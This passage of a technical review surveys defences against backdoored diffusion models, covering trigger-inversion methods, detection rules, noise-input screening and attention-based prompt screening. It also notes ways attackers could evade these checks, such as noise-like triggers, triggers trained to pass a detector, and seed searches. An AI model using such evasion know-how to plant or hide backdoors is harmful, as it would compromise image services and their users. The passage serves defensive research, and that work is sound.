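Mo and colleagues feed the network two inputs that contain the same candidate trigger but different noise, ε₁ and ε₂. For each input they subtract the true noise from the output. If τ is the real trigger, what is left is d_t·τ in both cases, as the last row of the table shows, and subtracting one remainder from the other gives zero for any value of d_t. The search minimises

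‖(M(x_t(ε₁, τ), t) − ε₁) − (M(x_t(ε₂, τ), t) − ε₂)‖ − w·‖τ‖

For models that predict something other than noise, the corresponding training target takes the place of ε.

Mo and colleagues justify the first term with the triangle inequality, which implies that half the size of the difference between two errors is at most the average size of the errors. The new loss is therefore a lower bound on the attacker's training loss and reaches its minimum whenever that loss reaches zero. The reverse does not hold, because a small difference shows only that the leftover error is nearly the same for both noise draws, which is also true when τ is zero and the network predicts the noise correctly.

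The term −w·‖τ‖ deals with that case by lowering the loss as the trigger grows, which pushes the search away from zero. The weight w is small, 0.00005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0005 for datasets with larger images. Mo and colleagues report that the search still ends near zero on clean models, and they use this when judging a model.

### The two stages of TERD's search

The defender still cannot compute x_t, because it depends on the attacker's target x_0 and the weight c(t) on the trigger, both of which are unknown. TERD approaches this problem in two stages.

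The estimation stage uses only the noisiest 1% of steps. On the 1,000-step schedule above, the target's weight in x_t is at most 0.7% there, and BadDiffusion's c(t) is at least 0.99. Mo and colleagues therefore replace the target with a surrogate image, a random Gaussian array, and set c(t) to 1:

x_t = a(t)·x̂_0 + b(t)·ε + τ

They also prove that, as noise accumulates, the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the noisy versions of the real target and the surrogate never increases. The stage runs for 3,000 updates and produces a rough trigger.

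The refinement stage is meant to replace the surrogate with the real target. At each of its 1,000 updates, it runs a ten-step DDIM sampler from the current τ and takes the resulting picture as x_0. For continuous-time models, it uses the similar Heun sampler instead. The sampler is differentiable, so gradients can flow back through all ten steps to τ. The loss averages two terms, one for the noisiest 1% of steps and one for the cleanest 1%, where x_t should be almost identical to the generated picture.

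As printed, the formula of the term for the clean end mistakenly sets x_t equal to the generated picture, with no noise. Both inputs would then be identical, their outputs would cancel, and the term would give no information about the trigger except its size. The algorithm in the paper's appendix still makes the input depend on ε₁ and ε₂, so the code presumably adds the small amount of noise that belongs at that step.

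Using both stages recovers the trigger more accurately than using either alone. Averaged over the three attacks, the Euclidean distance between the recovered and the true trigger was 18.33 with both losses, 21.90 with only the estimation loss, and 23.56 with only the refinement loss. Mo and colleagues suggest that refinement is hard to optimise from random noise, because the gradient has to pass through many network calls, and that starting from the rough trigger found by estimation helps.

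### How close the recovered triggers come

Mo and colleagues compared TERD with Elijah on CIFAR-10, averaging results over six trigger and target settings for each attack. They kept Elijah's original settings and timed TERD on one A100 GPU.

| Attack | Elijah: distance from the true trigger | TERD: distance from the true trigger | Time for TERD's search | Time to train the model from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
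| BadDiffusion | 32.90 | 20.69 | 11 min | 29 h 41 min |
| TrojDiff | 22.60 | 4.26 | 15 min | 45 h 29 min |
| VillanDiffusion | 43.03 | 30.03 | 24 min | 54 h 28 min |

A CIFAR-10 trigger has 3,072 values, so dividing the distance between the recovered and true triggers by √3,072, about 55, gives a typical error per value. TERD's error is 0.37 for BadDiffusion, 0.08 for TrojDiff and 0.54 for VillanDiffusion. Compared with the starting noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, only the TrojDiff error is small enough for the recovered trigger to be close to an exact copy. Distances are hard to compare across attacks because the triggers differ in size and strength.

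TERD cuts the distance by 81% for TrojDiff, 37% for BadDiffusion and 30% for VillanDiffusion. This is expected from the coefficients, since TrojDiff is the attack for which Elijah's equation is wrong. Elijah already used the correct value for BadDiffusion, so TERD's advantage there must come from something else, such as its longer search and its use of more than one step.

The search takes less than 1% of the training time in all three cases. A firm that has downloaded a single model can easily run it, but a platform that hosts thousands of models would need to set aside compute for it.

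A recovered trigger can be very different from the attacker's and still activate the backdoor. An and colleagues found that their recovered triggers usually looked different from the originals, which they attribute to the backdoor being imprecise, so that other patterns can also activate it. They don't consider this a problem for detection or repair. The difference matters more to a defender who wants to know what the attacker's trigger looks like, perhaps to search old logs for it.

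### PureDiffusion and the use of several steps

Elijah fits its equation at a single step, so a pattern can satisfy it by accident and have no lasting effect on the picture. The 2024 version of PureDiffusion by Truong and Le requires the same pattern to explain the network's output at several successive steps. They start from noise containing τ, denoise down to a randomly chosen step t, and minimise

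E‖M(x_t, t) − d_t·τ‖²

The gradient has to travel back through every denoising step between T and t, so memory limits restricted the search to the first ten steps. For most triggers, the search ran for 30 passes.

To compute d_t they derive the BadDiffusion formula given above and note that it contains the noise schedule but not the trigger. They also describe a way to measure it. The defender copies the suspect model, plants a backdoor with a known surrogate trigger in the copy, and runs the copy on noise that contains this trigger. The coefficient at step t is then the projection of the network's output onto the surrogate trigger:

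d_t = (M(x_t, t)·δ̂)/‖δ̂‖²

where δ̂ is the surrogate and the dot is an inner product. In their experiments the resulting curves were nearly the same for different triggers and targets.

Truong and Le present the accurate coefficient as the main improvement over Elijah. But for BadDiffusion, the coefficient d_t is 0.50 throughout the first ten steps, the same value Elijah uses, so it can't explain much of the gain. The gain more likely comes from fitting several steps at once.

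Elijah and PureDiffusion were compared on ten pairs of trigger and target, using CIFAR-10 models with BadDiffusion backdoors. The triggers included stop signs, a tree, a house and warning signs. On average, Elijah's recovered triggers produced the target in 50% of images and PureDiffusion's in 89%, the same rate as the attacker's original triggers. PureDiffusion's triggers were only slightly closer to the originals, though, with an average distance of 32.0 compared with 35.2 for Elijah's.

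All the success rates are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each test used only 16 images, so a gap between 87.5% and 100% would be two images. For a warning sign paired with a cat, the distance was 31.7 for PureDiffusion and 29.9 for Elijah, although the paper claims that PureDiffusion's distance is smaller in every case. For this pair, the attacker's own trigger worked only 62.5% of the time, while PureDiffusion's worked every time. An attacker could also use such an improved trigger.

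### The 2025 extension

The extended version by Truong and Le covers all three attacks and adds a second loss. They noticed that a backdoored network, given the trigger, moves towards the same target whatever the noise, so the network's output minus the noise should be equal for two different noise draws. TERD's difference term uses the same idea, derived differently. The second loss also needs no coefficient.

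The method first optimizes the multi-step loss for 30 passes over up to 50 denoising steps, then refines the result with the two-noise loss for 500 passes. An ablation supports using both losses.

| Loss | Share of images showing the target | Distance from the true trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step loss alone | 92.75% | 29.82 |
| Two-noise loss alone | 72.89% | 19.33 |
| Multi-step, then two-noise | 93.12% | 18.26 |

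The multi-step loss finds a trigger that works, and the two-noise loss makes it resemble the original trigger. Truong and Le include no counterpart to TERD's −w·‖τ‖ term, so starting the second optimization from a working trigger probably also keeps the trigger from shrinking to zero.

Truong and Le compared the method with Elijah and TERD on two sets of triggers. The default set comes from the attack papers and contains simple shapes such as a box or a small stop sign. Truong and Le chose the difficult set themselves, and it includes warning signs and a larger stop sign. The table gives the distances between the recovered and true triggers.

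| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 34.61 | 18.32 | 16.80 |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 37.56 | 28.53 | 17.47 |
| TrojDiff | Default | 24.75 | 4.88 | 6.02 |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 25.01 | 15.55 | 6.66 |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 39.64 | 27.50 | 25.54 |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 31.63 | 26.77 | 17.74 |

On the default triggers, the figures for the older methods, Elijah and TERD, are close to those that a separate group, Mo and colleagues, published. TERD is slightly ahead of PureDiffusion on TrojDiff's default triggers and slightly behind on the others. The methods differ much more on the difficult triggers, where TERD's distance for TrojDiff grows from 4.88 to 15.55 and PureDiffusion's barely changes.

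Truong and Le measured how often recovered triggers produce the target, using eight difficult pairs on DDPM models. On average, PureDiffusion's triggers produced it in 89% of images, Elijah's in 56% and TERD's in 36%. TERD's success rate was above 93% for three pairs and 0% for the other five. It probably failed on those five because its refinement stage treats whatever picture the current trigger generates as the attacker's target. If the first estimate is too poor to set off the backdoor, the stage refines the trigger against the wrong picture.

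Triggers are also harder to recover when less of the training data is poisoned. Truong and Le varied the poisoned share from 10% to 50%, with a small stop sign as the trigger and a pink hat as the target. Near 10%, Elijah and TERD struggled to recover a working trigger, while PureDiffusion still did fairly well. Mo and colleagues report perfect detection with TERD when only 2% of the data is poisoned. Both findings can hold if a poorly recovered trigger is still far enough from zero to reveal the backdoor, but the papers use different triggers, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

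### What PureDiffusion needs to know

Truong and Le assume a defender who knows nothing about the attack. Their evidence shows that the coefficient doesn't depend on the trigger's shape, but it does depend on the attack. Each of the three attacks has its own formula for the coefficient, and the defender has to pick one. The TrojDiff formula also contains the blending factor, and VillanDiffusion's contains a schedule that the attacker sets. The surrogate method has the same problem, because the defender must choose which attack to simulate on the copy.

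They also describe a grey-box setting, in which the defender sees the inputs, outputs and intermediate denoising results but not the weights. The method plants a surrogate backdoor in a copy of the model, then optimises the trigger by gradient descent through the network. This may let the defender work without knowing the noise schedule, but both steps normally need the weights, so it is hard to see how a customer of a closed service could carry them out.

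Truong and Le report a running time of about 40 seconds on an RTX 4090 GPU, compared with 11 minutes or more for TERD on an A100. By the two papers' own formulas, though, each method makes roughly 13,000 passes through the network. Forty seconds is plausible for the short multi-step stage alone, but it looks optimistic for both stages together and is unlikely to include the time spent planting a surrogate backdoor.

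### DIFFDEFEND and the limits of a linear shift

*A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling for Revealing and Eliminating* (2026) introduces DIFFDEFEND, which also fits the trigger at several steps. It starts from Elijah's condition and explains it with a first-order approximation. For a small shift in the input, the change in the network's output is roughly the Jacobian (the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the input) times the shift:

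M(x_t + λ_t·τ, t) ≈ M(x_t, t) + J·λ_t·τ

On this account, backdoor training adjusts the network until J·λ_t·τ equals λ_{t−1}·τ. The shift then passes from each step to the next, and each step gives the defender another equation for the same τ.

The account repeats the confusion in Elijah's notation. It uses λ for the shift in the noisy image and then sets the average predicted noise equal to λ_{t−1}·τ. For BadDiffusion, this would put the coefficient at the last step near 1 instead of the correct 0.50. The error may have little effect in practice, because DIFFDEFEND searches for the coefficient at step T along with the trigger. Searching for the coefficient also removes the need to guess which attack was used. But it allows an all-zero trigger as a solution, so this kind of search has to rule that out some other way.

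In experiments on two-dimensional Gaussian data, the linear approximation held while the trigger kept the network's activations in their usual range and began to break down when a large shift saturated them. According to the paper, it may also fail for highly nonlinear triggers and for text-to-image models, where the output depends on the prompt as well as the noise. Most tests of defences so far have used models that generate small images from noise alone, so the possible failure on text-to-image models matters to anyone vetting a system like Stable Diffusion.

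DIFFDEFEND's reported detection accuracy is close to 100% across three types of diffusion model and 13 samplers. An and colleagues reported nearly the same result for Elijah on the same three model types and the same number of samplers, but Elijah did far worse when Mo and colleagues, and then Truong and Le, tested it in other settings. DIFFDEFEND's figure should carry limited weight until another group has tested the method on triggers that its developers did not choose.

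## Deciding whether a model or a noise input is backdoored

Trigger inversion returns a candidate trigger for clean and backdoored models alike, so the defender still has to decide whether the candidate is evidence of a backdoor. Elijah bases this decision on the images the model generates when the starting noise contains the candidate, while TERD bases it on the candidate itself. If a deployed model accepts noise from outside, the operator also has to decide whether each noise input is backdoored.

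### Elijah's verdict from the pictures

An and colleagues generate 16 pictures from noise that contains the recovered trigger and compute two numbers from them. The uniformity score is the mean distance between pairs of pictures:

S = average of ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all pairs i ≠ j

The uniformity score S is low when the generated pictures are alike, and it is close to zero when the recovered trigger activates a backdoor with one fixed target. An and colleagues also use total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ and is therefore high for grainy pictures. They include it because attackers choose targets that look like real images, whereas a clean model has not been trained on shifted noise and usually turns it into poor pictures. In their illustration, a backdoored model has a uniformity score of 0.0001 and a total variation of 2,849, compared with 0.4757 and 4,398 for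 a clean model.

An and colleagues set the cutoff according to which reference models are available. With both clean and backdoored models, they train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They chose it because total variation runs into the thousands while the uniformity score stays below 1, and decision trees work without rescaling. With only clean models, they place the cutoff so that 5% of those models score below it, and they classify any suspect model below the cutoff as backdoored.

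An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. They trained the random forest on 80% of the clean models and on backdoored models from attacks other than the one under test. Its accuracy was 100% in every group of BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion models and 98.36% on TrojDiff. Cutoffs set on clean models did nearly as well, with accuracy from 92.04% to 100% for the uniformity score and from 96.36% to 100% for total variation. Elijah also detected every model in two smaller series, which varied the trigger size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels and the share of poisoned training data from 5% to 90%.

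The test included only about 30 clean models (20% of 151), so a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false positive rate of almost 10%. An and colleagues also seem not to have tested TrojDiff's attacks that aim at a whole class of pictures, since they count an attack as successful when a picture is close enough to one target image.

### TERD's verdict from the trigger

Mo and colleagues avoid the pictures altogether. They rely on the finding that TERD's search ends near zero on a clean model, and they measure how far the recovered trigger r has moved the noise distribution away from the ordinary one. For each of the n values in the array they compute the KL divergence between a normal distribution with mean r_i and standard deviation γ_i and the standard normal:

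d_i = ½·(r_i² + γ_i² − 1 − ln γ_i²)

For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, γ_i is 1 and d_i simplifies to r_i²/2. For TrojDiff, which also weakens the noise, the search estimates γ along with the trigger. The rule then uses the mean M and variance V of the d_i across all n values.

The table shows why the rule needs both, using three invented triggers for a CIFAR-10 model with 3,072 input values and γ equal to 1.

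| Recovered trigger | Mean M | Variance V |
|---|---|---|
| Small random leftovers with standard deviation 0.1, as a clean model might give | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.25 at every value | 0.031 | 0 |
| 1 inside a 3-by-3 patch, 0 elsewhere | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The faint trigger across the whole array has a mean six times the clean model's. The patch has a slightly lower mean than the clean model because it covers less than 1% of the array, but its variance is more than 40 times the clean model's.

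When only clean reference models are available, Mo and colleagues run the search on each one and compute the average and standard deviation of M and of V. They call a suspect model backdoored if either its M or its V is more than three standard deviations above the average. If M and V were normally distributed, about 0.13% of clean models would exceed each limit. But both are built from squares, so they may not be normally distributed, and the false alarm rate could be higher. When backdoored reference models are also available, they replace this rule with a one-layer neural network that takes M and V as inputs.

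Mo and colleagues used 100 clean models to set the limits. At 11 minutes per search, that takes about 19 hours of GPU time, plus whatever it takes to obtain the models. A defender might be able to reuse limits across model types, because M and V are averages and do not grow with image size. Mo and colleagues applied the network and limits from their CIFAR-10 experiments to models that generate faces at higher resolutions, and made no errors.

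Mo and colleagues report a true positive rate (TPR) and a true negative rate (TNR), but they count a clean model as the positive case, whereas most detection papers do the reverse. Their TPR is therefore the share of clean models that pass, and their TNR is the share of backdoored models that the test detects.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 clean and 120 backdoored models, TERD passed every clean model and caught every backdoored one for each of the three attacks. With only 100 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. The result also depends on how well the search works. With the estimation stage alone, the one-layer network passed only 33.33% of clean models and caught 88.89% of backdoored ones. With the refinement stage alone, it passed every clean model but caught only 77.78% of backdoored ones.

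### Why Elijah did worse in other tests

Mo and colleagues ran Elijah on the same models, and it did far worse than in its original paper. The last column of the table averages the two rates, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Attack | Reference models | Clean models that pass | Backdoored models caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 5 clean, 50 backdoored | 100% | 51.67% | 75.8% |
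| BadDiffusion | 100 clean | 68% | 21.55% | 44.8% |
| TrojDiff | 5 clean, 50 backdoored | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| TrojDiff | 100 clean | 60% | 47.50% | 53.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | 5 clean, 50 backdoored | 3% | 62.33% | 32.7% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100 clean | 50% | 58.33% | 54.2% |

The perfect 100% for TrojDiff in the third row is worthless, because Elijah called every clean model backdoored as well.

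The choice of reference models explains part of this. All 50 backdoored models came from one BadDiffusion setting, with a grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target. Mo and colleagues seem to have used the same set for both methods. A forest trained on 50 backdoored models and only five clean ones will tend to classify unfamiliar models as backdoored, which fits the results for TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. An and colleagues trained on about 120 clean models and a wider range of backdoors.

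A shortage of reference models can't be the whole explanation, though, since Elijah also did badly with 100 clean ones. If 5% of clean models fall below the cutoff, roughly 95% of similar clean models should pass, but here only 50% to 68% did. Either the clean models in the test differed from those used to set the cutoff, or Mo and colleagues set Elijah's cutoff in some other way. Their paper doesn't describe how they set it. Until the cause is known, the table is weak evidence about how Elijah would perform with a well-matched reference set.

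Mo and colleagues also object to Elijah's assumption that a backdoored model generates similar pictures. TrojDiff's target can be a whole class, such as horses, and pictures of different horses differ greatly pixel by pixel. The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain these results. With clean reference models, Elijah caught 21.55% of BadDiffusion's models, whose targets are all single images, and 47.50% of TrojDiff's.

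Mo and colleagues attribute the results to poor trigger inversion, which is a more plausible explanation. They found that the pictures made with Elijah's recovered triggers become much worse in some settings. If the recovered trigger does not activate the backdoor, the 16 pictures contain no trace of the target, so Elijah's two metrics are of little use. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Diff-Cleanse*. They trained Elijah's random forest on clean and backdoored models, as the original paper prescribes, and measured how often Elijah's recovered triggers produced the attacker's target. The forest was always right on BadDiffusion, in agreement with An and colleagues. On VillanDiffusion's latent diffusion models of faces, the recovered triggers never produced the target and the forest's accuracy was 50%. On VillanDiffusion's CIFAR-10 models with fast samplers, the triggers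 produced the target 9% of the time and accuracy was 62%. An and colleagues had reported 100% accuracy for both groups.

Yet Jiang and colleagues also found two groups of VillanDiffusion models on which Elijah was 100% accurate even though the triggers it used produced the target in only 0% and 12% of pictures. The forest must have detected some other difference between the clean and the backdoored models. That difference could be a side effect of the attacker's training and might not appear in the next suspect model. A defender who uses Elijah should look at the 16 pictures as well as the scores. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that a detection without a visible target is hard to trust.

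The same advice applies to TERD, which gives its verdict as two numbers, without images. Its perfect record comes from tests on triggers already published in the attack papers. Truong and Le report that Elijah and TERD also detect backdoors less accurately in the harder cases where their searches work poorly.

### Verdicts that need no reference models

Truong and Le combine the two kinds of evidence in PureDiffusion. They generate one batch of pictures with the recovered trigger and one without it, then compute the mean pairwise distance within each batch. If the distance without the trigger is at least five times the distance with it, they treat the model as potentially backdoored. For example, if pictures made without the trigger are 0.45 apart on average, the test flags the model when pictures made with it are 0.09 apart or less. The baseline comes from the suspect model itself, so this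 part of the test works without another model for comparison.

A backdoor with many different target pictures could pass the distance test, so Truong and Le add a KL test like TERD's, with a threshold set on clean models. An attacker could evade the KL test with a trigger that resembles Gaussian noise, though evading both tests would also require varied targets. But the KL test brings back the need for clean reference models.

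Jiang and colleagues also judge a model only by its pictures, but they compare the pictures using a pretrained image encoder, which turns each one into a vector. Two pictures count as similar if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.9, and the method calls a model backdoored if the largest group of similar pictures makes up at least half of the batch. The test can handle a target that is a class, such as horses, because pictures of two different horses can have similar vectors even though their pixels differ. On TrojDiff models with class targets, Jiang and colleagues report 100% accuracy, although the recovered triggers produced the target class in only 71% to 73% of pictures. Across the full test of 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, accuracy was at least 97% in every group. The method might miss a backdoor with several unrelated target pictures if none of them accounts for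 half the outputs.

Jiang and colleagues found that clean models also have noise patterns that make all the pictures alike. These "natural triggers" are a problem for every test that treats similar pictures as a sign of a backdoor. The resulting pictures are usually meaningless, such as a plain black square or a field of noise. Jiang and colleagues exclude them by requiring each picture's entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are, to be between 0.1 and 8.5. Without that requirement, accuracy fell from 100% to 65% on BadDiffusion, from 97% to 51% on VillanDiffusion and from 100% to 75% on TrojDiff. Similar pictures are therefore poor evidence of a backdoor unless they also show something an attacker could have wanted.

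### Checking one noise array without knowing the trigger

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) distinguishes three general approaches to defence: trigger inversion, auditing the generated pictures, and detecting and blocking anomalous starting noise before it reaches the model. Checking the noise takes little compute because the distribution of clean starting noise is known exactly.

*DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses only that fact. It sorts the values of the incoming array into a 50-bin histogram, does the same for ordinary Gaussian noise, and computes the KL divergence between the two histograms, which it calls the Poisoned Distribution Discrepancy. Two clean arrays also differ a little by chance, so the detector sets its cutoff three standard deviations above the average score of clean arrays. About 99.8% of clean arrays pass.

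| Starting noise | Score at 32 by 32 pixels | Score at 64 by 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Cutoff | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| With TrojDiff's trigger | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| With BadDiffusion's trigger | 0.269 | 0.260 |

The cutoff is lower for the larger arrays because they hold four times as many values, so their histograms fluctuate less. The detector caught every array with a trigger in these tests, which reduced the attack success rate to zero.

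Part of this success probably comes from TrojDiff's blending factor of 0.6, which gives the noise in the array a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1. By the KL formula above, this narrowing would give a score of ½·(0.36 − 1 − ln 0.36), or 0.19, even if the trigger were blank. The measured score was 0.183, so the detector's result on TrojDiff may come mainly from the weakened noise and only slightly from the trigger image.

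A histogram also discards the position of every value, which makes small patches hard to find. If an attacker adds 1 to every value in an 8-by-8 patch of a 32-by-32 array, about 6% of the values shift and the score rises by roughly 0.003, a tenth of what clean noise scores by chance. Sui and colleagues leave patch triggers out of their study because they consider a patch a special case of blending that is easier to see, but nobody looks at the noise in a running service. They also show that an attacker can train a trigger to pass their detector.

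### Checking one noise array against a recovered trigger

A defender who has already recovered a trigger can use a much stronger test. Mo and colleagues compute the probability density of the input x under the ordinary distribution and under the one centred on the recovered trigger, and block the input if the second density is higher.

When the noise has standard deviation 1 in both cases, the comparison reduces to simple geometry. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

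½·‖x‖² − ½·‖x − r‖² = x·r − ½·‖r‖²

The test therefore blocks x when it lies closer to the trigger r than to zero, or equivalently when its projection onto the direction of the trigger, x·r/‖r‖, exceeds ‖r‖/2. For clean noise this projection is a standard normal number. For noise with the trigger it is a normal number with mean ‖r‖ and standard deviation 1. The cutoff lies halfway between the two means, so the share of clean arrays that the test blocks and the share of triggered arrays that it misses are the same:

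error rate = Φ(−‖r‖/2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the defender knows the trigger exactly, no other test has a smaller sum of the two error rates.

| Length of the trigger, ‖r‖ | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 3 in 10 million |
| 20 | less than 1 in 10²² |

A trigger of length 20, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 array, shifts each value by only 0.36, well within the ordinary range of the noise. The likelihood test still makes almost no errors because it adds up the small shifts from all 3,072 values. The patch that the histogram missed has 192 shifted values and a length of √192, or about 13.9. The likelihood test would miss it about twice in a trillion tries.

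A shift of the same size per value is also easier to detect in a larger array. Shifting every value by 0.1 gives a shift of length 5.5 at 32 by 32 pixels, with an error rate of 0.3%. At 64 by 64 pixels, the length is 11.1 and the error rate falls to about 1 in 70 million.

Mo and colleagues tested 50,000 noise arrays and made no errors on clean or triggered noise for any of the three attacks. When the trigger is known exactly, the formula predicts less than one error in 50,000 once the length exceeds about 8. One check took less than 0.003 seconds.

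In practice the recovered trigger differs from the real one. If the real trigger is r, the recovered one is r̂ and the distance between them is D, the same geometry gives

share of triggered arrays missed = Φ(−(‖r‖² − D²)/(2·‖r̂‖))

The test works as long as D is clearly smaller than the length of the real trigger. Suppose both triggers have length 25. At D = 20 the test misses about 3 triggered arrays in a million, at 24 it misses 16%, and at 30 it misses nearly all of them. False alarms remain negligible at every distance because they depend only on the length of r̂. This helps explain how TERD can screen inputs perfectly even when its recovered trigger is far from an exact copy of the real one. It also fits the results Mo and colleagues got when they dropped one stage of the search. Every clean array still passed, but the test caught only 94.44% of triggered arrays without refinement and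 89.19% without estimation.

### Who can set the starting noise

These input checks matter only if customers can submit a noise array or a starting latent, or if the attacker supplied or altered the sampling code.

If the server draws the noise itself from a sound random generator, a noise trigger can activate only by chance. For a trigger r, clean noise lands as far along the trigger's direction as typical triggered noise with probability Φ(−‖r‖). This is less than 1 in 10⁸⁸ for a trigger of length 20 and about 1 in 32,000 for one of length 4. At length 4, ordinary customers would occasionally generate the target, which gives attackers a reason not to make a trigger very short.

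Many services let customers choose a seed, the number the server uses to generate the noise. A customer who knows the trigger could search for a seed whose noise resembles it. With a trigger of length 4, this takes tens of thousands of tries, which a program can do offline if the noise generator is public. With a trigger of length 20, no search would succeed. Operators can prevent this attack by adding fresh randomness to every request.

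An operator who draws the noise can still run the histogram check to guard against tampered code. The check belongs immediately before the denoising network, because a malicious sampler could add the trigger after an earlier check. But TrojDiff's sampler also changes the later denoising steps, so the operator still needs to review the code.

Inpainting needs separate treatment because customers supply a picture that can contain the trigger. An and colleagues report that Elijah's model-level test detected a backdoored inpainting model. The two input checks do not apply to these pictures because they assume that clean inputs are Gaussian noise.

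Drawing the noise on the server also leaves the backdoor in the weights, where it becomes usable again if the company later lets customers supply the noise or passes the model on to somebody who does. A model-level test before release is therefore worthwhile even when the current service is safe from noise triggers. Neither precaution protects against triggers in the prompt, because customers of a text-to-image service write their own prompts.

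## Screening prompts by looking inside the model

An operator who has the model's weights can check a prompt for triggers by reading values inside the network as it generates the image and comparing them with the values that harmless prompts produce. Several detectors work this way, but they differ in which values they use, whether they need examples of triggered prompts, and how much of the image the model must generate before they can check the prompt.

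### Attention maps that resemble each other

In a clean model, the cross-attention maps of different words are usually bright in different places. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, found a different pattern in models backdoored with Rickrolling the Artist or VillanDiffusion. When the prompt contained the trigger, the maps of the other tokens took on the shape of the trigger's map. They call this assimilation, and suggest that a trigger has to suppress the rest of the prompt to force its own content into the picture. (This is not the group that developed Neural Cleanse, whose first author is also named Wang.)

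T2IShield has two detectors, which both start by averaging each token's map over the 50 denoising steps. The first measures how far the maps lie from their common mean:

F = (1/L)·Σ_i ‖M_i − M̄‖_F

L is the number of tokens, M_i is the averaged map of token i, and M̄ is the mean of all the maps. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A low F means the maps are alike, and the detector flags a prompt if F is below 2.5.

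The invented example below has two words and only four image regions.

| Case | Map of the first word | Map of the second word | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Trigger gives both maps the same shape and strength | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0 |
| Trigger gives both maps the same shape but different strengths | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 0.19 |

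According to Wang and colleagues, Rickrolling's triggers behave like the case in the second row, and VillanDiffusion's behave more like the one in the third. F is therefore closer to its clean value for VillanDiffusion, and the two groups overlap more.

The second detector, which they call covariance discriminative analysis, keeps more information about how the maps vary. It flattens each map into a list of numbers and uses principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, to reduce the list to 20 numbers, S_i. It then computes the covariance matrix

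C = (1/(L−1))·Σ_i (S_i − S̄)(S_i − S̄)ᵀ

This matrix is 20 by 20 however long the prompt is, so the detector can compare prompts of any length. Covariance matrices do not form a flat space in which a linear boundary makes sense, so the detector takes the matrix logarithm, log C = U·log(Σ)·Uᵀ, where C = UΣUᵀ is the eigendecomposition. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the direction that best separates the logarithms of clean prompts from those of triggered ones. A prompt with fewer than 21 tokens gives a matrix with some zero eigenvalues, which have no logarithm, so an implementation has to add a small constant first.

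Wang and colleagues fitted both detectors on 3,000 clean prompts written by real users and 3,000 triggered prompts. They tested the detectors on another 3,000 of each, using the same two attacks with new triggers and targets. The covariance classifier's F1 averaged 88.9% over the two attacks, compared with 86.5% for the threshold on F.

| Detector | Attack | Precision | Triggered prompts caught | F1 | Clean prompts flagged |
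|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on F | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% | 8% |
| Threshold on F | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% | 49% |
| Covariance classifier | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 3% |
| Covariance classifier | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% | 23% |

The last column follows from the precision and the share of triggered prompts caught, assuming each test had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. Despite its F1 of 86.9%, one classifier flags almost a quarter of clean prompts.

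Both detectors also need triggered prompts from known attacks. A defender with an unfamiliar model has none, and would have to backdoor other models and hope that the unknown attack is similar. When Wang and colleagues trained the covariance classifier on VillanDiffusion alone, it caught only 67.6% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts. The simpler threshold did better in the same transfer test, with an F1 of 94.7%.

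The check takes about a hundredth of a second, but it needs the maps from all 50 steps, so the operator has to generate a whole picture before learning that the prompt is suspicious.

### Attention that changes too slowly

In a later paper, *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers looked at how attention changes from one denoising step to the next. The text encoder ends every prompt with a token whose vector summarises the whole text. With a clean prompt, this end token's attention map changes faster than the other tokens' maps in the early steps. The researchers attribute this to attention moving from the summary to the individual words. With a triggered prompt, the end token's map changes more slowly.

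The simpler version, DAA-I, measures the change in token i's map at step j as

Δ_i(j) = ‖M_i(j+1) − M_i(j)‖_F

and subtracts the average change of the other tokens from the change of the end token, summed over a few early steps:

score = Σ_j [Δ_end(j) − average of Δ_i(j) over the other tokens]

If the end token's map changes by 0.006 at each of three steps and the others by 0.004 on average, the score is 0.006. If the end token's map changes by only 0.003 at each step, the score is −0.003. The detector flags a prompt when the score is at or below 0.00048.

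The second version, DAA-S, also takes account of how the maps influence each other. It gives each token a single number, collects these numbers in a vector X, and lets them evolve according to

dX/dt = F·X + c·A·X

F is a diagonal matrix with negative diagonal entries, which make each token's number shrink towards zero. A links tokens more strongly when their maps are more alike, and c sets how strongly the tokens influence one another. The score is calculated as before, but with the change in each token's number instead of the change in its map.

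Wang and colleagues trained six backdoored models for each of five attacks. They used prompts from four of the six models to choose the steps and the cutoff, and tested on the other two. One of the attacks, IBA, is their own. Its trigger is a sentence structure rather than a word, such as "The child at table drew on big paper" in place of "The child drew on big paper at table". IBA's training also makes the model's internal response to triggered prompts resemble its response to clean ones.

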